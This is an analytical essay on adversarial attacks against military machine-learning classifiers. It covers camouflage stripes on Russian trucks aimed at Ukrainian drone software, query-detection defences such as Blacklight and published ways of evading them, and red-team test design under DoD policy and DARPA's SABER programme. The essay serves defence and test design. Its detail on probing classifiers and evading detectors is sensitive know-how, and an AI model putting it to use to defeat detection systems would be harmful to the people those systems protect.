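Russian forces started painting black and white stripes on military trucks in the spring of 2026. This is the public case that most resembles an attack on a learned classifier. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* links the stripes to Ukraine's use of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone. The Hornet's software can flag a vehicle for its operator to select, and the drone then completes the attack itself.

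Two engineers told RFE/RL why the paint might work. A classifier learns from labelled pictures, and most of its pictures of Russian trucks would have shown plain green ones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said stripes make a truck unlike anything in that training set. He expects the benefit to be brief, because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians could then change the pattern.

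Others doubt that the stripes do much. The Economist, in an article relayed by UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки у "зебру*, points out that most drones still have human operators, whom the paint would hardly fool. An operator using a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes, according to the Ukrainian publication Defence Express, quoted in Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*. *俄烏戰爭︱俄軍車外塗「斑馬紋」迷彩抗烏無人機獵殺* (2026) reports that a pro-Russian blogger was also sceptical. Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* think the idea makes almost no sense against machine vision. They point out that navies painted ships this way in the First World War to mislead optical rangefinders, which work differently from software.

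None of these reports measures an effect. The open-source group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May, but the published count doesn't separate striped trucks from plain ones or include the number of trucks that drove past unharmed. The stripes only began to appear towards the end of that month, so the count is at best a baseline.

There are signs that the Russians are experimenting. Later pictures show a truck with swirls instead of stripes, and a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage". He said Ukraine was adapting too, but gave no details. If the Russians record which trucks survive and repaint others accordingly, they are using each truck to probe the classifier. But they could equally have chosen both patterns from general knowledge of how classifiers learn, without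 using results from the field.

The Russians would be slow to learn from truck journeys whether the paint works. A truck's safe arrival is ambiguous, since there may have been no drone nearby. Suppose drones hit plain trucks on 10% of journeys and the paint cuts this to 5%. The Russians would need records of about 435 journeys by striped trucks and as many by plain ones, on similar roads and days, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test. The Ukrainians could retrain their software before then, which could make the result obsolete. The Ukrainians could measure the paint's effect much faster by running their software on drone footage of striped trucks, but they have published no such test.

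Maurin wants armies to aim deception at automated classifiers as well as at commanders. He distinguishes this from what he saw at Pokrovsk, calling the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys. He thinks a new false signature may work against a classifier at first and stop working once the classifier has been trained on confirmed examples, but he doesn't say either outcome is automatic.

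## What slows an enemy's learning, and at what cost?

The Russians would learn little about their stripes from truck journeys, because a truck can arrive safely for many reasons. A defender can create the same difficulty on purpose. Some measures give the enemy less information, while others make the information less reliable or put it out of date. A defender can also watch for probing. These measures usually reduce short-term protection or the defender's knowledge of how well the system works.

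### Fewer answers

*Emission control* means restricting when and how a force's radars and radios transmit. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* lists three purposes: making units harder for enemy sensors to find, stopping friendly systems from interfering with one another, and protecting deception plans. Slowing an enemy's learning is a side effect, since the enemy can't observe a radar changing modes when it isn't transmitting.

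Suppose an enemy needs 74 flights to find a gap, as in the earlier calculation, and makes ten a week. If the radar transmits only a quarter of the time, at moments the enemy can't predict, about one flight in four produces a result, and the search takes about 30 weeks instead of seven. But the radar detects nothing the other three-quarters of the time, so the defender needs another way to notice an attack, such as cameras or microphones. The US Army's 2022 field manual, quoted in CRFS's *Tactical EMCON Risks*, tells leaders to balance "the risks to the force with the risks to the mission". According to the U.S. Army article, unclassified doctrine offers little guidance on how to do this, and modern units also depend on heavy radio traffic.

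A crew can instead keep its radar on and hold its fire. This saves a missile and makes sense against an unarmed drone that is heading nowhere important, but the crew often can't tell whether a drone is armed. Firing at only some drones can also give the enemy new information. If a battery fires only at drones that come within five kilometres of an ammunition store, the enemy will learn roughly where the store is after a few flights.

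### Modes kept back for war

*JP 3-13.1*, a US joint publication on electronic warfare that *JP 3-85* later replaced, includes terms for both sides of this contest, "electronic probing" and "wartime reserve modes." A reserve mode is a way of operating, such as a set of frequencies or pulse patterns, that the owner keeps secret in peacetime. The enemy can therefore record only the ordinary mode until the crew switches to the reserve mode.

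The crew may have almost as little experience of the mode as the enemy. Shephard Media's *Crowded spectrum and operational security pose major challenges* reports that secrecy prevents US forces from making full use of many electronic-warfare capabilities in exercises. The problem dates from the Cold War and has grown as more civilian and military users crowd the radio spectrum. An officer named Lyke told Breaking Defense that exercise organisers also often forbid electronic-warfare units to jam because it would disrupt other units' training. He thought those other units needed to train under jamming.

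Testers face the same restrictions. Suppose they have flown 299 targets against the ordinary mode and 29 against the reserve mode, without a failure in either. With 95% confidence, the ordinary mode is at least 99% reliable and the reserve mode at least 90%. The reserve mode may well be better, but a commander who switches to it gives up a well-tested mode for a much less tested one.

Switching to a reserve mode may also leave old weaknesses in place. The mode protects against what an enemy has learned only if it changes the part of the system the enemy learned about. New pulse patterns, for example, can defeat an enemy jammer tuned to the old ones, but an unchanged classifier still has the same failure region.

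For learned classifiers, the nearest equivalent is a spare model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report on US military systems, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested what they call shelved models. The owner splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, fields one and keeps the rest in case an enemy steals it. The split makes every model weaker. An image classifier trained on all the data was right 73% of the time on normal pictures and 18% of the time under an attack built on a substitute model. When the researchers trained three models on a third of the data each, the same attack cut their accuracy to between 10% and 12%, about as good as guessing among the ten categories. The report recommends spares only where theft of the model is likely. The test used one small classifier, and an owner with plenty of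 data would lose less accuracy.

A reserve mode starts to lose its value as soon as the enemy can observe it, so timing matters too. Using the mode in a minor clash gives the enemy time to study it before a major one, but a commander who waits too long may lose the radar before using the mode at all.

### Delayed and misleading answers

Errors slow a search, and a defender can add them deliberately. Suppose a crew ignores a randomly chosen share $q$ of the drones that it detects. Silence then becomes weaker evidence of a gap. By a standard result in information theory, each answer carries at most

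$$\log_2\!\left(1+(1-q)\,q^{q/(1-q)}\right)$$

bits. If the crew ignores half of the drones, the limit is 0.32 bits, and finding one threshold among 30 levels takes at least about 15 probes instead of five. To impose those ten extra probes, the crew has to let half of the drones it detects fly past. Few commanders would accept that against armed drones. Randomised classifiers, which build the chance into the software, involve a similar trade.

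Delaying a reaction is less drastic, but how long a crew can wait depends on the reaction. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour comes six kilometres closer if the crew waits two minutes before firing. Moving a launcher or changing a radar setting can often wait until the next day, when the enemy will find it harder to connect the change with a particular flight.

A defender might also create a false gap by ignoring drones of one design until the enemy sends a large force of them. A cautious enemy may want 29 flights without a reaction before trusting the gap. If one in ten of those drones carries a bomb, the defender will let about three bombs through before the large force arrives.

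A defender trying to mislead the enemy risks less by faking a reaction than by withholding one. A crew can point its tracking radar at a flock of birds without letting anything through, although every transmission helps the enemy locate the radar. Hiding a radar's objective also weakens the defense relatively little, because the radar keeps tracking every target.

Software defenders have had the same debate. Li and colleagues considered sending attackers misleading outputs but chose to reject suspicious queries instead. Misleading an attacker takes more computing and record-keeping, and the defender must avoid returning a correct answer by accident. But attackers can also learn from rejections. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Markov Games*, describe an attack that adapts by tracking which queries the defender rejects. They argue that defenders need active responses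 such as misdirection, because a classifier can't redraw its boundary mid-attack. In their experiments on image classifiers, attackers who learned from the responses got past defences with fixed settings, so the researchers made the defence learn as well. An enemy who learns from a battery's responses could likewise get past a single fixed deception routine.

### Answers that expire

Updates reduce the value of what the enemy has already learned. Zhang and colleagues draw this lesson from the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices. Success depended on how quickly a side noticed that the enemy had defeated a device, withdrew it and issued a replacement.

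They estimate that, for a modern AI system, writing a patch or a new tactic takes days to weeks and training people takes weeks, but installing software takes only hours. They give no typical time for noticing the problem, because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. If noticing takes two weeks, the patch one week and the training three, the gap stays open for six weeks.

An update made in response to a failure comes after the enemy has found the gap, so it can only shorten the time the enemy has to exploit it. To interrupt the search for a gap, the defender has to change the system before anyone notices a failure, and at intervals shorter than a search takes. The changes also have to affect the features the enemy is exploring, so moving only the threshold may not be enough.

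Many radars and warning receivers also rely on a *threat library*, a file of known signatures that the system checks detections against. A new entry can be quick to add, but it covers only a threat that someone has already recognised. Retraining a model has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to find and identify vehicles in radar images, then added the simulated echo of a corner reflector, a small metal shape that returns a very strong signal. The model's score, which rewards both finding a vehicle and identifying it correctly, fell from 57% to 32%. After retraining, it scored 56% on vehicles with a reflector at the centre, but the defender already knew what form the trick would take.

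The owner also needs to know how the retrained model does on vehicles without a reflector, because fixing one weakness can create another. A run of 299 successes applies only to the version tested. Repeating it at 20 flights a day takes 15 days, so if the system were updated every two weeks, each version would be replaced before its test was finished. A smaller change might justify a shorter test, but even a small change to a learned model can affect how it handles inputs the change wasn't meant to address.

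Approving a software patch may take longer than writing or testing it. Patt told Congress that the Pentagon's security approval for software can take months or years, and that one programme or service often can't rely on an approval granted to another. A new block of core software for the F-35 fighter can take years, far longer than the roughly two weeks that he estimates a new weapon stays effective in Ukraine. He also described some progress. In the 2023 fiscal year, the US Navy sent part of a major programme's software to a ship over the air for the first time, and updated it the same way a few weeks later.

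### Noticing the probes

Attackers probing an image classifier send it many nearly identical pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. Blacklight, a detector that Li and colleagues published in 2020, looks for these near-duplicates. It rounds each pixel value to a coarse step, so that tiny changes disappear. It then slides a window along the picture and converts each short stretch of values into a code, using a secret random number so that attackers can't predict the result. A small picture yields 3,053 codes, of which Blacklight keeps 50 as a fingerprint. If more than 25 of those 50 match the fingerprint of an earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the new one.

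Li and colleagues tried this against five attacks on four image tasks. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded. It detected four of them after two to seven queries on average and flagged at least 95% of their queries. It detected the fifth, Boundary Attack, after 19 to 48 queries. When Blacklight rejected the pictures it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. In these tests it flagged fewer than one ordinary picture in a thousand.

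A detector has to keep catching an attacker's queries after the first alarm. An earlier detector also noticed the attacks, but it cleared its records after each detection and caught fewer than 2% of the queries. Attackers who carried on from another account succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. Blacklight also clears its log periodically, perhaps once a day, so an attacker could stop at each rejection and wait for the next reset. Li and colleagues calculated that the fastest such attack would take 1,092 days, because it needs so many queries. A log cleared daily would barely slow an enemy who needs only 74 flights and makes ten a week, so a weapon's log has to go back months.

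Two of their other tests are closer to field conditions, where drone designers are likely to make few probes and large changes. When they thinned the recorded attacks to 50 queries, Blacklight still detected at least 89% of them, but with only ten queries the rate ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the attack. When they let the attacks change the picture four times as much, the detection rate for two of the five attacks fell to 40%.

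Later research also assumed more capable attackers. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) concludes that such attackers can still defeat *stateful* defences, which remember earlier queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that attackers can evade a detector that compares queries one pair at a time by adjusting their changes so that no two queries look too much alike. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues evaded Blacklight without using its rejections as a guide. Detectors that draw on more than similarity appear to do better. In one set of tests on malicious software, *MalProtect* (2023) reports that attackers evaded older stateful defences more than 60% of the time in most cases, compared with a peak of about 18% for its own detector, which combines several signals.

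### When the probes are aircraft

Blacklight works because ordinary pictures differ from one another, but ordinary radar targets are often alike. Airliners follow the same routes every day, and one gull looks much like another on radar. In the closest published parallel, which uses security camera images, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed the first 50 queries of each attack among 7,000 harmless images, including 2,000 camera stills with similar backgrounds (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*). The table gives averages over five attacks, with results for small pictures first and larger ones second.

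| Detector, as tested by Lee and colleagues | Attack queries caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97%, 91% | 31%, 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 67%, 54% | 0%, 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' two-stage detector | 100%, 100% | 0%, 6% |

Stills made up 29% of the harmless images. With its default settings, Blacklight wrongly flagged close to that share of the small pictures, as it would if it mistook nearly all of the stills for an attack. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed a third or more of the attack queries.

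Lee and colleagues' own detector adds a second stage, which raises an alarm only if the classifier's confidence drifts over a series of similar images. Confidence tends to drift during an attack because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, whereas Lee and colleagues expect it to vary without a trend for harmless stills. The second stage needs at least 15 similar images, and the detector identified attacks within an average of 20 queries on small pictures and 45 on larger ones. An enemy looking for a single threshold may need only five probes and would finish before the second stage could begin. Confidence may also drift on ordinary tracks, for example when the weather changes over several days.

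Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that crowded traffic limits any detector of this kind. In a simple version of their argument, the detector flags two tracks if they are no more than a distance $\tau$ apart. Let $M$ be the average distance between two ordinary tracks, and $\alpha$ the share of ordinary pairs that the detector wrongly flags. The remaining pairs are all more than $\tau$ apart, so $M$ must be at least $(1-\alpha)\tau$, and therefore

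$$\tau\le\frac{M}{1-\alpha}.$$

If ordinary traffic keeps to a few routes, $M$ is small, so the defender must either set $\tau$ low and miss probes that the enemy spaces further apart, or accept many false alarms. In tests on two collections of a million images each, Hooda and colleagues found that catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attack queries spread out.

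A longer log also produces more false matches. If a new ordinary flight has a 0.1% chance of matching any one stored track, and the log holds 1,000 tracks, the flight has a 63% chance of matching at least one, assuming the matches are independent. But short, separate logs miss an enemy who spreads probes across several sites. Online services must also choose between a log for each account and a shared one, and Blacklight uses a shared log. Military units sharing a log would also have to agree on what counts as the same object, since two radars at different angles can record different echoes from one drone.

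An alarm is also harder to act on in the field than online. An image service can reject a suspicious picture with little harm even if the sender was innocent, but a battery that doesn't respond to a suspicious drone has to let it fly past. The alarm may be more useful to the engineers, as a warning to change the system before the enemy completes its search.

### The defender's own data

Emission control restricts the radio traffic that shared logs depend on. More generally, a system that hides its reactions from the enemy also gives its owner less to learn from. Suppose 300 drones cross a battery's area in a month. If the crew engages all of them and never fails, the owner has good evidence of at least 99% reliability against that mix. If the crew holds its fire nine times out of ten, the owner has only 30 engagements, which support a claim of about 90% even if none fails. A real gap also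 takes longer to show up, because a run of misses that would have appeared in one day of normal firing might take ten.

Deliberately not responding to some drones can also mislead the owner's analysts. Unless the crew records which drones it chose to ignore, an analyst who sees only the outcomes may count them as misses and order a repair the detector doesn't need.

A crew that holds its fire can still recover part of the loss by saving the detector's score and, if the radar was on, the drone's track. The enemy can see neither. The owner then learns whether the detector worked, but not whether the missile would have hit.

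## How can tests account for an enemy who learns?

To measure how well a detector would work late in a campaign, testers need a *red team*, a group that plays the enemy and changes tactics after seeing how the detector reacts. US policy already calls for testers to query AI-enabled systems and try to evade them, but it does not specify how many tries they get or what they may see.

### What American policy asks for

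The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. The manual requires this testing to include interrogation, evasion and extraction. The glossary defines interrogation as querying a system to obtain information or responses, which covers probing. But it defines extraction as using AI to retrieve features from data, so a test team could follow the glossary exactly and never try to copy the classifier.

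The paragraph on live-fire testing doesn't say how many queries testers should make, what they should see in return or how they should report the result. According to CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, Pentagon manuals set the requirements and guidebooks explain how to meet them. A guidebook would therefore be the natural place for these details.

The manual also requires an independent test set that the developers never see. The set must contain unfamiliar inputs and should grow over time. This makes it harder for developers to tune a system to the test. But no input in a stored set depends on the system's last answer, so a detector could do well on every version of the set and still have a gap that an enemy would find in 30 probes. The manual doesn't yet apply to reinforcement learning, so it wouldn't cover a radar that learned its behaviour by trial and error.

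In 2023 a National Academies committee explained why good rules would be hard to write. It found that researchers were measuring attacks on benchmark datasets that can't simulate operational attacks, and that defences built against known attacks don't work against new ones. It also found that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together was poorly understood, which matters for any weapon whose crew decides whether to believe the display. The committee wanted testers to work closely with red teams, because testers can check only for threats that somebody has already thought of. It proposed red-team research on an enemy who relies on camouflage, concealment and denial rather than breaking into networks. Such an enemy has to learn mostly from what the system does in the open.

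### SABER

Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gives this as a reason for SABER in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). In the 24-month programme, a red team attacks existing military systems in field exercises.

The programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes two series of exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make a small drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. Each series lasts nine months, with experiments at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team's score is

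$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C},$$

where $P$ is the share of normal performance that remains under attack, $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to exceed the first experiment's by 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three.

Four experiments on one system would produce a learning curve of sorts, but the score can rise without the attack doing any more damage. If the weights are equal and $P$, $T$ and $C$ all start at 0.6, halving the time the red team needs raises $R$ by 20%, which meets the target for the third experiment even though the vehicle drives no slower. For the drone, the slides define $P$, presumably by mistake, as the failure rate divided by the success rate, so a more damaging attack would lower the red team's score.

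SABER's plan to vary the red team's access comes closer to a test of learning. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will compare several levels of access, from white-box, in which the red team knows the system's internals, to black-box and hidden-box. Comparing black-box with hidden-box results could show how much an enemy gains from first contact. It is less clear what the red team will see. Asked whether the red team could track the vehicles during a run or only between runs, DARPA answered that it would learn from the operational assessments but would have no back-and-forth with the vehicles' own team. The score counts time and cost but has no separate term for probes or lost equipment.

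DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the known contracts came later. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Each first exercise follows four months of planning (SIGNAL Media, *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*), so the ground-vehicle series probably began in mid-2026 at the earliest. No results appear to be public as of October 2026.

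### A test that measures learning

In a test of learning, the red team would get only the feedback that an enemy would have. If an enemy could see missile launches and intercept radar signals, the red team would get both, after a realistic delay, but not the classifier's score. The testers would set the number of probes and the permitted losses in advance. At fixed points, such as after 0, 10, 30 and 100 interactions, the red team would name its best tactic and the testers would fly it several times. They would keep the results of these flights from the red team, which could otherwise use them as extra probes. The testers would then plot reliability against the number of interactions.

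The testers should record whether each drone reached its target as well as whether the classifier recognised it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think-tank, points out that technical measures may not track performance in the field.

The patchy detector from the earlier example shows how such a curve differs from a single figure. It always catches 99% of drone designs and never catches the rest. Suppose a rival detector misses any drone 3% of the time, purely by chance. The red team tries random designs until one gets through and then keeps using it. Averaged over many red teams, reliability in the scored flights would be:

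| Interactions so far | Patchy detector | Rival detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% |
| 30 | 73% | 97% |
| 100 | 36% | 97% |
| 300 | 5% | 97% |

A buyer who saw only the first row would choose the patchy detector, which falls behind its rival after three interactions.

The limit on losses also changes the curve. Every failed probe against the patchy detector draws a reaction. If the red team loses a drone with each reaction and can lose only 30, the search ends after 30 failed probes and average reliability never falls below 73%. Updating the detector also helps the defender. If engineers replace it after every 30 interactions, and each replacement makes the red team's earlier results useless, reliability moves between 99% and 74% and averages 86%. Anyone who publishes a curve therefore has to state the loss limit and whether the system changed during the test.

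The table shows averages, but results would vary widely between red teams. The patchy detector would be 99% reliable against each team until that team found a gap, and 0% reliable afterwards. A single team has a 37% chance of finding nothing in 100 interactions, and the testers might then wrongly conclude that the detector has no gap. If five teams work separately, the chance that they all find nothing is below 1%. If each team makes 100 probes and the testers fly five scored flights per team at each of four points, the whole test takes 600 flights, about twice as many as the zero-failure test for 99% reliability.

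Five scored flights are enough to expose a gap that a drone can exploit every time, but too few to show that a tactic fails. A detector that catches a drone only 55% of the time still has a 5% chance of catching five in a row. Testers therefore need more scored flights to establish that the detection rate is steady than to see it fall.

### How large should the budget be?

One objection to this test is that any limit on the red team is meaningless, because a real enemy will have more time, people and ingenuity than a few contractors on a range. Anderson's low opinion of paid evaluators supports this objection, as does an enemy's ability to pool results or query a captured system. The National Academies add that attacks that seem to need full access to a system may still succeed without it if an enemy develops them on a more accessible model and they transfer to the target.

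The opposing argument is that a red team with unlimited access measures a threat that can't occur in the field. Zhang and colleagues at RAND make a detailed case for this. They imagined US forces searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted signals, while the enemy tried to hide it. They concluded that attacks of this kind pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies. The attacks take a great deal of knowledge to design, many proposed delivery methods are impractical, and the enemy often has cheaper and more effective ways to hide. If US forces combine several sensors, the enemy may have to fool more than one.

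RAND's experiment suggests that denying the enemy information may not help much. Zhang and colleagues compared attackers with five levels of knowledge about their image classifier. An attack developed on a substitute model cut the classifier's accuracy to 18% without using its training data or structure. Blurring the substitute's training pictures to imitate a different sensor raised accuracy only to 20%, while giving the attacker perfect knowledge lowered it only to 8%. The researchers delivered these attacks digitally, which they call the best case for the attacker. They recommend that the Pentagon run similar studies on the models it uses.

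The substitute-model attacker sent no queries, so the curve needs a scored point at zero interactions. A well-informed red team may do damage on its first flight, and the curve would then start well below the acceptance figure. Given RAND's point about cheaper methods, the rules should also allow ordinary tricks such as flying low, waiting for fog or throwing a net over a truck. A red team limited to specially computed patterns will underestimate an enemy who can use these tricks.

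A curve partly resolves the disagreement because readers who expect a persistent enemy can look at the result after 300 interactions, while those who expect a cautious one can look at the result after 30. It can't correct for a weak red team, since a more skilful enemy would find the same gap sooner. Apart from luck, the curve therefore shows the best performance a defender should expect against an enemy at least as capable as the red team. If the enemy might capture the system, testers need a separate curve, made by a red team that has had the hardware on a bench for a month. Giving a red team unlimited access is still the better way to find flaws for engineers to repair, but it reveals little about how reliable a system will be in the second month of a war.

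### Watching for discovery after fielding

The Department of Defense manual requires each programme to have a plan for monitoring the system after fielding and criteria that trigger new tests. Testers must also enable timely detection of *data drift*, a change in the inputs that a system receives. Drift is a warning sign of a learning enemy, who shifts the mix of targets towards whatever works. But a detector doesn't log the drones it misses, so its log may show only that a familiar kind of target has become rarer. To find the misses, analysts need other evidence, such as wreckage, damage on the ground or tracks from a neighbouring radar.

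A count of misses takes a long time to reveal anything. Suppose a battery was 99% reliable in testing, then faces 100 drones in a month and misses three. If nothing has changed and misses are independent, the chance of three or more is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{100}{k}(0.01)^k(0.99)^{100-k}\approx 0.08 .$$

In an army with 12 such batteries, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have three or more misses in a given month through luck alone, though an analyst with only one battery might find such a month suspicious. If the enemy had found something that tripled the miss rate, a battery would have three or more misses in 58% of months, so a bad month could also mean discovery. If the analyst had put the chance of such a discovery at one in ten beforehand, exactly three misses should raise it to about 29%, which is a reason to investigate but not to rebuild the detector.

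The features that missed drones share can be more informative than the number of misses. If the enemy flies ten designs equally often and misses are random, the chance that three missed drones all share a design is one in a hundred. Such a cluster suggests a gap, but the enemy may not know about it, since some drones are harder to detect than others. If that design then makes up a growing share of the enemy's flights, it is more likely that the enemy has found the gap. The same reasoning applies to misses that share a route, an altitude or a time of day. Several similar flights just before the first miss would also be suspicious, because the enemy may have been using them to search for a gap.

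Any of these patterns justifies a new test, and the test can be small because the analyst knows what to fly. Suppose the suspected gap lets the drone through nine times out of ten. In three test flights, there is a 97% chance that at least two drones will get past. If there is no gap and the system still stops that design 99% of the time, the chance is about three in 10,000.

The monitoring itself needs testing. For monitors that watch for a failing model, the National Academies suggest that testers deliberately cause a failure and check that the monitor detects it. Under the manual, testers should also support systems that can revert to an earlier version if performance deteriorates. Reverting makes sense after a faulty update, but it could restore a gap that a learning enemy has already found.

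### What stands in the way

Live flights are expensive, and exercises are short. SABER's experiments will last at least seven days each. At ten flights a day, a red team would get 70 interactions in a week. The earlier four-feature search needed 74, so the team could not quite finish that search in a week and would have no flights left for scoring.

Testers can run thousands of probes in simulation, but the simulated reactions have to be realistic. If the simulated crew fires at every detection, each reaction will be a clearer signal than it would be in war, and the red team will learn too fast. If the simulation leaves out radio traffic that an enemy could intercept, the red team will learn too slowly. Live exercises have a similar problem, because a crew that knows it is being tested may watch its screen more closely than usual. Testers could run the search in simulation and then repeat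 some of the probes with live crews to see whether the reactions match.

Everyone at SABER's exercises needs a security clearance, and DARPA will review any paper before publication. Publishing a curve with the tactics behind it would give the enemy a guide, and even the curve alone would suggest how long a search should take. Governments will therefore probably classify such curves, which would make it hard for allies and outside researchers to compare systems or check the method.

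Qualified red teams are scarce. In March 2025 Bastian told prospective bidders that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, that there was no range for practising combined physical and digital attacks, and that the tools were inadequate. SABER is meant to help fill these gaps, but it will form one model team, which will be new to any given system only once. After that, the team could realistically play an enemy who has already fought an earlier version. To test the next version against an enemy who has never faced the system, testers would have to find new people and get them security clearances.
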